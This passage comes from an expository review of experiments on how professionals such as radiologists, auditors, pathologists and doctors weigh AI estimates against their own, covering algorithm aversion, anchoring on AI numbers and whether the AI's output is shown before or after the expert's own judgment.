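final log-odds = d × (own log-odds) + b × (strength of the AI's evidence)

An ideal user would set both weights, b and d, to 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. The radiologists' average weights were 0.88 for their own view and 0.26 for the AI's evidence. The 0.26 is a weight on evidence, so it isn't comparable with the weight on advice in judge-advisor experiments. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

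These two errors do not simply cancel. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 30%, and the AI gives an output that is four times as common in patients with the finding as in patients without it. With the average weights, she moves to about 40%. She should have moved to 63% if the AI picked up something she had missed, but stayed near 30% if it reacted only to the shadow she had already noticed. Telling her to trust the AI more would therefore help in the first case and hurt in the second, and telling her to trust it less would do the reverse.

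A radiologist should sometimes move away from the direction the AI's estimate implies. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding and the AI gives this patient a 30% probability. Someone who knew nothing else should become more suspicious. But a radiologist who sees a prominent shadow may take the 30% as reassuring, because the AI processed the same shadow and would usually give a higher probability if the finding were real. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading pointed radiologists the wrong way. Seeing the estimate made those assessments worse, though an ideal user would have improved them. In another 25.1%, treating it as independent pointed radiologists the right way without exaggerating the evidence, and those assessments improved substantially. The rest got slightly worse, and the overall effect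 was close to zero.

The randomised comparison directly shows the harm from uncertain predictions, and the harm remained when the researchers tried other standards of accuracy. The evidence that radiologists neglected the overlap is less direct. It depends on which of three models fitted best, and on the assumption that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything relevant she saw in the image. The weights are also averages across radiologists who differed, and 48% of them did better with the AI than without it. CheXpert is an old system that gives a number without reasons, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to generative AI.

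Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists keep using such an AI in this way, a hospital should let the AI decide many cases alone and give most of the others to a radiologist who does not see its output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the hospital should give far more cases to a radiologist with the AI's help.

### Recommendations of unknown accuracy

The radiologists knew a good deal about their AI, including how it had performed in earlier studies, and had seen 50 examples of its output. Many people who receive an AI's recommendation know much less. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied this situation with 377 members of the US public. (A "DGP", or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives.) Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person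 was over 21. They then saw an "AI Assistant" recommend either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The researchers told half the participants nothing about the AI and told the other half how accurate it was overall and for each age group.

The AI was correct on 76.3% of the faces. Participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 61.8% of the faces before they saw the AI's recommendation and for 66.2% afterwards, so they would have done much better by always following it. They left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of cases, and 8.5% of participants never changed any estimate.

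The revisions were rare, but their sizes are more surprising. When participants had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI recommended "Over 21", their estimates rose from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. When their estimate was just below 50%, the same recommendation raised it by only about 8 points. If the AI's errors are independent of the participant's, the ideal pattern is nearly the reverse. The AI recommended "Over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so the recommendation should multiply the odds by 2.75. That raises 2.5% to about 7%, and 45% to about 69%. Participants seem to have overreacted when they were nearly certain and underreacted when they were unsure. Some of the apparent overreaction may have been sensible, though, because people who are right about 62% of faces should probably not be 97.5% sure of many of them.

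Fairly confident participants hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them. Agreement was decent evidence, but most participants did not use it. Two sources that look at the same photograph will share some errors, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between independent sources. However, the participants and the AI agreed on 62.5% of the faces, not far above the roughly 56% expected from their accuracy if their errors were unrelated.

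Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule describes the average response well. If the recommendation fits what a person already believes, she keeps her estimate. Otherwise, she moves it about 56% of the way toward 50%, the nearest estimate that the recommendation would allow. This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in average responses, against 42% for a log-odds model like the one Agarwal and colleagues used. The rule described individuals less well, and the log-odds model fit some of them better. People may treat a bare recommendation as a claim to accept or resist, but a probability as something to weigh. However, when Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiology data, they found hints of the same pattern, with the largest revisions where a fairly confident AI contradicted a confident radiologist.

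Telling participants how accurate the AI was made almost no difference to how they revised their estimates or how accurate they became. One reason may be that participants who weren't told had already guessed its accuracy fairly well, at 67% on average. But an overall accuracy rate also leaves out what a person needs to weigh a particular recommendation. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need to know how informative the AI is on cases like the one in front of them and how much its prediction depends on what they have already seen. A hospital or an audit firm could estimate both from its own past cases if it had recorded what its experts thought before they saw the AI's estimate.

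## Whether experts treat AI advice differently from human advice

An expert who gives an AI's estimate little weight may distrust AI, or she may trust nobody's estimates but her own. Researchers can tell which only by comparing how much weight she gives the same advice from an AI and from a person. Algorithm aversion means using advice less when people think it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation means using it more. Researchers have found both. The two best-known papers appear to contradict each other, but they measured different things, and most of their participants were not experts.

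### Choosing a forecaster and weighing a forecast

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose whether to tie their pay to a person's predictions or a statistical model's. In the first, 361 participants and the model used the same application data to predict how successful MBA students had been. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw how they had done, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their bonus for the next ten students, at a dollar for each prediction close to the truth.

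For those ten students, the model's predictions were off by 22 percentile points on average and the participants' by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. The pattern held in a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers, where the model's errors were about half the size of the participants'. It also held when people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's.

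People lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes, but seeing their own mistakes hardly changed their confidence in themselves. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who hadn't seen its predictions and about 2.6 among those who had. Average confidence in their own predictions stayed between 2.5 and 2.7, whether or not they had seen their results.

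Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. In one of the airline experiments, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen the model's predictions expected about 15. The model got 6 right, so seeing its predictions had made people's expectations more accurate. Their mistake was to bet on their own predictions rather than the model's, since people got only about 2 of the 50 right.

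This kind of bet is all or nothing, so participants could not use the model for most students and overrule it for a few. The later *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Judge-advisor experiments always let the judge adjust the advice.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the judge-advisor design and changed only the label on the advice. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, then all saw the same advice of 163 pounds. This was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and was one pound off the true weight. The weight on advice was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. The corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for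 predictions about the pop charts, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions about whether one stranger would be attracted to another. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

None of these participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake. People in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who hadn't seen the model perform also either preferred it or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues then repeated the airline task without giving anyone feedback. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the algorithm, but only 66% did when it was their own. Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore people's attachment to their own judgment, which also makes them discount advice from other people.

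People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one person's guess and the algorithm's as based on the guesses of 314 people. Participants gave the single guess a weight of 0.24 when it should have received about one half, and gave the algorithm's advice 0.34 when an average of 314 guesses should receive nearly all the weight. They therefore underused the algorithm's advice by more than the person's.

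### Security professionals, auditors and doctors

Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 people who worked on national security, most of them for the US government, and compared them with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph. They also estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The advice on these three events was the average forecast from a large public tournament, labelled as coming either from the forecasters or from an algorithm.

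The public gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the roughly 30% common in advice experiments. They discounted advice from people heavily too, so this isn't algorithm aversion as defined above. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but the public's were more accurate when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

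The accuracy result depends on only three events, too few to show how good either the advice or the professionals were. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, but 1.55 on sanctions, because the forecast was 12% and a government imposed them two days before the deadline. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 someone would have scored by answering 50% to all three questions. A better reason to think the professionals gave the advice too little weight is that the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a single one.

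The security experts also knew more about security than about forecasting. They rated how often they made forecasts at work at an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.3 for the public. But other professionals behave similarly. Logg and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which experienced attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did when estimating verdicts.

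A study of auditors provides better evidence that professionals sometimes discount AI in particular. Suppose a bank's managers expect $20 million of its loans to go unpaid, and a specialist at the audit firm puts the figure at $30 million. The auditor has to decide how much of the $10 million difference to ask the bank to correct. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's estimate in this way. Some believed the evidence came from a human specialist, and others from their firm's AI system. Those who believed it came from the AI proposed smaller adjustments to management's estimate.

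The difference was larger when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs. That is surprising if people trust algorithms most on questions with hard data. Perhaps objective inputs made management's figure look easier to defend, so auditors needed less reason to set the AI's evidence aside. The evidence was otherwise the same, so its source mattered. But the experiment doesn't show which adjustment was the right size, and the auditors who heard from a human specialist may also have adjusted too much or too little.

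How much experts discount AI advice probably varies. Commerford and Holman (2022) argue in *Evidence specificity and auditors' heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists* that auditors use the source as a mental shortcut, mainly when they aren't thinking hard about the evidence. In newer work reported by Gies College of Business (2025), Commerford and Jenny Ulla found that reliance also depends on how a firm describes its AI's ability to adapt. Publishing an AI's track record may increase reliance less than a firm hopes. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that a high but imperfect accuracy rate did less to increase reliance on algorithms than on human advisors, especially for decisions about what to report rather than how to run the business. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people forgive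 human errors more easily than algorithmic ones.

Doctors in one study were much more willing to change their estimates. Pálfi and colleagues (2022) asked general practitioners to estimate patients' risk of cancer before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues give the average weight on advice in that study as about 0.54, well above the roughly 0.3 they describe as typical. The doctors kept their first estimate in 29% of cases and fully adopted the algorithm's estimate in 27%, so the average again combines very different responses. Telling half of them how the algorithm had been built and tested made no difference.

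The general practitioners received advice only from an algorithm, so their results cannot show whether they would have treated a colleague's estimate differently. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) made that comparison in an experiment with radiologists. The radiologists rated identical advice as worse when it carried an AI label, but the label did not change how much they relied on the advice or how accurate they were.

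Professionals therefore vary in how they treat AI advice. The auditors used it less than human advice, the security professionals used little advice of any kind, and the radiologists used both kinds equally, though they said they thought less of the AI's. The tasks differed as well as the professions, so it would be rash to conclude that auditors are more averse to AI than radiologists.

### Why preferences predict use poorly

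The radiologists' ratings did not match their behavior, and this seems to be common. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), people forecast world events with advice from humans and algorithms. Participants said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but these preferences did not affect how far the advice moved their forecasts. They responded mainly to how close the advice was to their own forecast and how confident the advisor was.

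One explanation is that analysts compare the sources with each other when they state a preference, but compare the advice with their own forecast when they revise it. An analyst can judge whether a 60% chance of a ceasefire is plausible regardless of whether a person or an AI produced the estimate. She may also prefer a human advisor for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as being able to ask questions.

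Surveys about who should make a decision are even less informative about how people use advice. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (*On Preferring People to Algorithms*, 2025) presented ten scenarios, most of which involved serious risks, to representative samples in six countries, and a strong majority preferred a human decision-maker. A doctor could agree with that majority and still move her risk estimate halfway toward an AI's, because she would be the one making the decision.

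*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of a meta-analysis, reports that "bystanders", who only evaluated advice, judged human and AI advice about equally good. People who had to decide whether to follow the advice generally preferred it from humans, though less so when the decision had little personal relevance. So a doctor might rate an AI highly in a demonstration but hesitate when it disagrees with her about a patient. However, the research is about consumers deciding for themselves, and professionals usually decide for someone else. It also covers recommendations such as health plans, which may explain why the result differs from Logg and colleagues' experiments on numerical estimates.

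When people predict from a set of cues, such as an applicant's grades, they prefer algorithms until they get feedback on results, and then prefer human judgment. Studies of time series, such as monthly sales, have found the opposite. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, point out that researchers asked people for their preference in the first kind of task but measured their use of advice in the second. This difference in method could explain the contradiction.

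Two measures of use can also disagree with each other. In the city-manager game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the researchers estimated in two ways how much weight 69 participants in a university course gave to each source of advice:

| Source of advice | Weight from a regression | Average of participants' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Company's AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
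| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The company's AI comes first by one method and last by the other. This can happen because large disagreements count for more in the regression. Neither ranking is reliable, because the margins of error on the regression weights overlap almost entirely, and every participant saw the three sources in the same order and on different tasks. The advice was also written in advance, not produced by an AI or an expert. The game's only finding about the label is that it made no difference large enough to detect.

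In the same game, an AI's influence depended on whether participants obtained its estimate. When both AIs' estimates appeared automatically, participants gave 28% of the weight to the personal AI, 37% to the company's AI and 35% to their own forecast. In the rounds that required a code, they obtained the personal AI's estimate 51% of the time when the code had four characters, but only 25% of the time when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in ten rounds, and three obtained it every time. Some participants had tried but run out of time, so not consulting an AI doesn't always mean that someone didn't want its advice.

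### Does expertise protect against bad advice?

There is some evidence that experts are harder for AI to sway, which people often assume makes them safer users of it. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to change their answers to match an image model's, and pathologists with more years of practice relied less on AI. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a computer disagreed with it.

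Rahman and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern among 240 Americans who had invested in shares. Participants ranked three real, anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. Of those who called themselves beginners or intermediate investors, 52% changed their ranking, compared with 39% of those who called themselves advanced or expert. This difference could be due to chance, as it was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The less experienced group also felt more influenced by the AI and gained more confidence from the conversation, and those differences remained significant after the correction. The more experienced investors rated the AI as more ethical and sincere, although it seems to have influenced them less.

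It is hard to say whether resisting the AI was wise in this experiment, because no ranking was correct, so participants who changed their minds had not made an error. The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders, and the AI argued for it with real evidence.

Discounting is justified when the expert is more accurate than the AI or has information that it lacks, and unjustified when she only believes so. An experienced person should usually give an AI less weight than a novice does, because her own estimate is better. But the right amount also depends on the AI. Suppose an auditor's estimates of unpaid loans have a typical error of $10 million and a trainee's have a typical error of $20 million. The auditor habitually gives an AI's estimate a weight of 0.2, and the trainee gives it 0.7. If everyone's errors are unrelated, the formula for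 combining estimates gives these results for a weak AI and a strong one:

| AI's typical error | Auditor's ideal weight | Auditor's actual error | Trainee's ideal weight | Trainee's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.20 | $8.9 million | 0.50 | $15.2 million |
| $5 million | 0.80 | $8.1 million | 0.94 | $6.9 million |

With the weak AI, the auditor's caution is exactly right and the trainee is too trusting. With the strong AI, the trainee ends up more accurate than the auditor, even though the trainee's own estimates are twice as far off. The auditor is equally cautious with both AIs, but with the strong one her caution makes her less accurate than she could be.

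Logg and colleagues found that security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate because of it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a similar result from 1986, when Arkes, Dawes and Christensen found that people who knew more about the subject relied less on a statistical rule and did worse because of it.

A low average weight on AI advice is therefore not evidence that expertise is protective. Suppose a doctor rejects half of an AI's correct suggestions and half of its wrong ones. She avoids half of its errors but also loses half of its help, and her choice of which suggestions to reject is no better than chance. Expertise protects her only to the extent that she rejects wrong suggestions more often than right ones. None of the comparisons of experienced and inexperienced users above shows this selectivity. To detect it, researchers would have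 to measure experts' responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, preferably including cases in which the expert knows something the AI does not.

If the AI is more accurate overall, an expert should usually start from its estimate and depart from it only for a specific reason, such as information the AI lacks. Long experience, or a general feeling that the figure is too high, is a weaker reason, because her past accuracy already reflects both. This rule is hard to follow for someone who learned to distrust earlier software, and it requires her to know that the AI is more accurate on cases like hers.

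Experience with AI may affect how people treat its advice, separately from their expertise in the subject. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft in a simulated security task, with help from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, and those with a little more tended to trust it too readily. This excess trust levelled off among people who knew the most about AI. The participants were members of the public, so the study cannot show how military officers would behave, but it suggests that an officer with decades of service and only a few weeks' experience of AI could still be a novice at judging its advice.

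## Anchoring on AI numbers

An expert can move toward an AI's estimate without deciding to trust it. Anchoring happens when a number pulls a later estimate toward it more than the information in that number justifies. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes the best-known demonstration, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. People who had seen 10 typically answered 25%, and those who had seen 65 typically answered 45%.

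The anchoring index is a common measure of the effect. It divides the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between the numbers they saw, which here gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. The index resembles the weight on advice, but it compares people who saw different numbers, so nobody has to give a first estimate.

An anchoring index of 0.36 clearly reflects a mistake when the number comes from a wheel that has nothing to do with the United Nations. If the number comes from an AI, people may have learned something from it, so the same index may not reflect a mistake.

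### When following an AI is not anchoring

Collins argues that researchers often call people anchored when those people are only using the information they have. His main example is an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and picked practice cases that matched that figure. In the real test, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%. Workers who had 25 seconds per student disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than workers who had 10, and the researchers concluded that extra time reduces anchoring.

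The workers had good reason to believe the 85%, so Collins doubts that following the AI was a bias. In a second experiment, people with the AI did worse than people without it on the cases where it was wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence of harm from anchoring. But people with the AI did better on the cases where it was right, and they could have avoided the losses only by ignoring it completely. The answers were also just "pass" or "fail", so nobody could tell whether a worker had started from the AI's answer and adjusted, or had deferred to it.

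Collins thinks that people usually move too far from a good model's estimate. He reanalysed data from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, which let people modify a model's forecasts. Those who chose to use the model and could change ten of its forecasts made its predictions worse on average.

Agreement with an AI is weak evidence of anchoring, since people seem to treat its output partly as information. In an experiment on guessing ages from photographs, Kovach and colleagues found that participants who believed the AI to be 20 percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.07 more weight, while those who were 20 points more confident in their own estimates gave it about 0.06 less. Still, a person can learn from an AI's estimate and also end up too close to it.

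To answer the objection, an experimenter could show people a number and convince them that it is random. Any movement toward it would then be anchoring. A more informative experiment would show two groups the same number, telling one that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a random-number generator. The second group's movement would measure anchoring, and the extra movement in the first would measure how much people thought they were learning from the AI. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses this comparison with language models as subjects. It calculates an anchoring index for numbers described as coming from a "reliable reference source" and another for identical numbers described as coming from a random generator, then subtracts the second index from the first.

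The experimenter could instead calculate how much weight the AI's estimate deserves, based on its accuracy and its overlap with what the expert knows, and check whether she gives it more. But she may do so because she overestimates the AI's accuracy, which is a mistaken belief and not anchoring, so the experimenter would also have to ask her how accurate she thinks the AI is.

### Advice that people know to be useless

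In *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (Schultze, 2010), a dissertation on the overuse of worthless advice, human judges saw numbers that supposedly came from a computer's random number generator and had no validity. They gave much more weight to advice from supposedly competent advisors but could not fully ignore the random numbers.

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) followed this up with four experiments. Judges again moved toward advice they had been told was useless. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for intentional use of the advice, which some judges might have made if they suspected it was worth something. The pull from anchoring was about the same whatever the quality of the advice.

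Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. In four experiments, people gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still affected their final estimates. The more people used advice, the more their confidence changed. Their use of anchors had no such link with confidence, so they apparently did not regard the anchors as informative. It made no difference whether the source was a human or a computer.

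If anchoring pulls people about as strongly toward bad advice as toward good, it doesn't always make them less accurate. Suppose a doctor means to give an AI's estimate a weight of 0.3 and anchoring raises this to 0.4. If the estimate deserves a weight of 0.8, anchoring has corrected a little of her excessive caution. But if the AI has confused two patients and its estimate is worthless, she will end up a tenth of the way toward it even if she knows this and means to give it no weight. A warning to disregard the number may not undo the effect, so a hospital that discovers such a mistake should preferably get a fresh estimate from a colleague who hasn't seen the number.

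### House prices and dice

Expertise does not prevent anchoring. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents in Arizona visit a house and value it, using information packets that were identical except for the listing price. Agents who saw a listing price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The average valuations differed by $7,379 and the listing prices by $18,000, which gives an anchoring index of 0.41. The index was 0.48 for business students doing the same task, so the agents were only slightly less affected. Most agents denied that the listing price had influenced them.

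Collins's objection applies to this case too. A listing price usually reflects what the seller and another agent think a house is worth, so it would be odd to give it no weight. The experiment is better evidence that professionals don't notice how much a number influences them than that the influence was unjustified.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) ruled out this explanation by using dice, which nobody could reasonably think contained information about a crime. They gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them throw a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. The participants said whether the sentence should be more or less than that number of months and then chose a sentence. Those who threw a 3 chose 5.3 months on average, and those who threw a 9 chose 7.8, an anchoring index of 0.42.

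The case was hypothetical, and the experimenters required everyone to compare the sentence with the dice total. People given an AI's estimate aren't usually asked to make such a comparison, although a doctor who wonders whether a patient's risk can really be as high as 40% is making a similar one. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a version of the dice experiment in which the average sentence given by Jev, an AI decision model, also changed with the total on the dice.

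### Why a number has this effect

Psychologists have three main explanations for anchoring, and none has fared very well in recent tests. The oldest is that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. Epley and Gilovich (2006) suggested that they stop at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose an auditor thinks a client's bad loans could plausibly be anything from $15 million to $30 million. If she starts from an AI's estimate of $10 million, she will stop near $15 million, and if she starts from $40 million, she will stop near $30 million.

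The insufficient adjustment model predicts that people with less time to adjust will stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people and could not confirm it (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, December 2025). They recommend discarding the current version of the model, though they think another model of adjustment is the most promising direction for research. Rastogi and colleagues did find that time mattered, but Collins points out that their result was barely significant and that they had not preregistered their analysis.

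Mussweiler and Strack (1999) proposed that anchors work through memory. An analyst considering whether the chance of a ceasefire could be 60% would look for facts that fit that figure, such as a recent prisoner exchange, and those facts would then come to mind more easily when she made her own estimate. However, Harris and colleagues (2019) repeatedly failed to replicate a key result of this theory. The theory might also matter less for language models, because a model that gives reasons for its 60% supplies the favourable facts itself, so the analyst doesn't have to recall them.

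A third possibility is that the anchor changes how people use the scale. According to Frederick and Mochon (2012), someone who has just thought about 15 pounds feels that 1,000 pounds is enormous, so they give a lower figure for a giraffe's weight even though they don't think the giraffe is any smaller. If anchoring works this way, a doctor who sees a low AI estimate might write down a lower risk for a patient without being any less worried.

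Anchoring disappeared in two of Röseler and colleagues' studies, in which people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. This would be expected if anchoring depends on the use of numbers. But the researchers changed the response format to allow faster answers, not to test this explanation, and the result could have other causes. There is no good theory yet for predicting when an AI's estimate will anchor an expert. It would also be hard to identify the experts most at risk, because Röseler and others (2022) analyzed more than 50,000 estimates and concluded that measures of individual susceptibility to anchoring are unreliable.

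### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues ran the most direct study of anchoring on a medical AI's numbers. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI. The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

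The AI was a working image model, not a simulation. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. The experts saw its percentage, the cells it had detected and some example images meant to explain its output. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

In Rosbach and colleagues' regression, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate 0.44. The experts' average error was lower with the AI than without it.

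| | No time limit | Ten seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct judgments overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in overturned judgments | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

To count harmful changes, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with the AI, the expert moved her estimate across this threshold to the AI's side. In 38 of these cases, or 7% of all 560, her first estimate had been correct and her final one was wrong. In the other 29, the switch corrected an error. The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average.

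The 7% is similar to the 6–11% that an earlier review found in other areas of medicine. It is a share of all 560 judgments, including those in which the AI could not have misled the expert, so it understates how often the AI misled experts when it could have.

Time pressure didn't change how often the AI overturned a correct judgment, but the resulting errors were larger. With only 19 cases in each group, this difference is uncertain. The experts also gave the AI more weight when they were short of time. That could be stronger anchoring, or it could be sensible, because their own estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry.

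More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The predicted gap in reliance between those with under 5 years of experience and those with over 15 was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. Those who were confident while using the AI relied on it more, but this may be because agreeing with it made them confident.

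### What the pathology study cannot separate

Rosbach and colleagues call any systematic shift toward the AI's estimates anchoring. By that definition, even an expert who makes perfect use of a good AI is anchored. The researchers recognise that relying on the AI can be reasonable, and cite a rule of thumb that independent advice should get a weight of about one half. The experts gave the AI's estimates less weight than that, so the average weight can't show that they relied on the AI too much.

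The researchers also found that experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The researchers conclude that the experts could partly recognise poor advice but not disregard it. However, the 0.30 isn't necessarily a bias either, because an expert who doesn't know the right answer should often give some weight to an estimate that turns out to be worse than hers.

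A more basic problem is that no group did the task twice without the AI. Suppose a pathologist never looked at the AI's estimates in the second round, and her errors in the two rounds were unrelated and about as large as the AI's. Her first estimate and the AI's would then be equally accurate, so they would predict her second estimate equally well. The regression would give each a weight of about one half, even though the AI had no influence on her.

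Real pathologists probably make many of the same errors on the same image twice, which would reduce this effect. The improvement in accuracy also suggests that they did use the AI. But its true influence was probably smaller than 0.44, and measuring the difference would require a group that repeats the task without the AI. The comparison of good and bad advice has the same weakness. The AI is most likely to be closer to the truth than an expert when her first estimate is unusually far off. A second look would then tend to bring her nearer to the truth, and so to the AI, even without its advice.

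The same group had earlier studied whether pathologists prefer AI advice that fits their own assessment. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 when it agreed with their initial view and 0.43 when it did not. The first figure has a standard error of 0.17, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A better version of the pathology experiment would add one group that repeats the task without help and another that sees numbers it knows are random. Comparing the two would show how much a number shifts experts' estimates when they know it is uninformative.

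### Seeing the AI's estimate first or last

One precaution against anchoring is to have experts make their own estimate before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before they saw the AI's output and could then change their answers.

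The AI gave a percentage for each finding and marked it with a red triangle if that was 60 or higher. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 71% of the marked findings, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. The first group agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so they gained little accuracy overall. On the findings with the most reliable answers, seeing the AI first raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was correct and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for those who saw the AI first, 90% for those who saw it last, and 94% for the AI alone.

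The red triangles help separate the AI's influence from the information it provided. A finding at 61% is barely more likely than one at 59%, and the radiologists could see both percentages, so the triangle added almost no information. Those who saw the AI first still reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% among those who diagnosed first. Fogliato and colleagues interpret the larger jump as anchoring, and it is hard to explain as a reasonable response to evidence. But the triangle might also have worked by drawing attention, since a radiologist with 33 boxes to fill in may look harder at the marked ones.

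The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. They stuck to their first answers, as people often do, and so lost much of the benefit of a system that was more accurate than they were. Each X-ray took about three minutes either way, but the study had too few radiologists to detect small differences in time or accuracy.

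Experiments with members of the public had similar results. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people made eight numerical estimates and saw an anchor either before or after background information. Their estimates were about halfway from the anchor to the truth when the anchor came first, compared with about two thirds of the way when it came second. *First Impressions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI summaries of product reviews. The summaries had the most influence on people who saw them before the reviews, especially when the summaries were negative. People who had already read the reviews often did not revise their opinion.

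The order mattered less in a trial with a language model that discussed its diagnoses. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who first answered alone scored 75%, then 82% after consulting it. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but doctors who used the AI from the start scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so staying close to its answers helped accuracy in this case.

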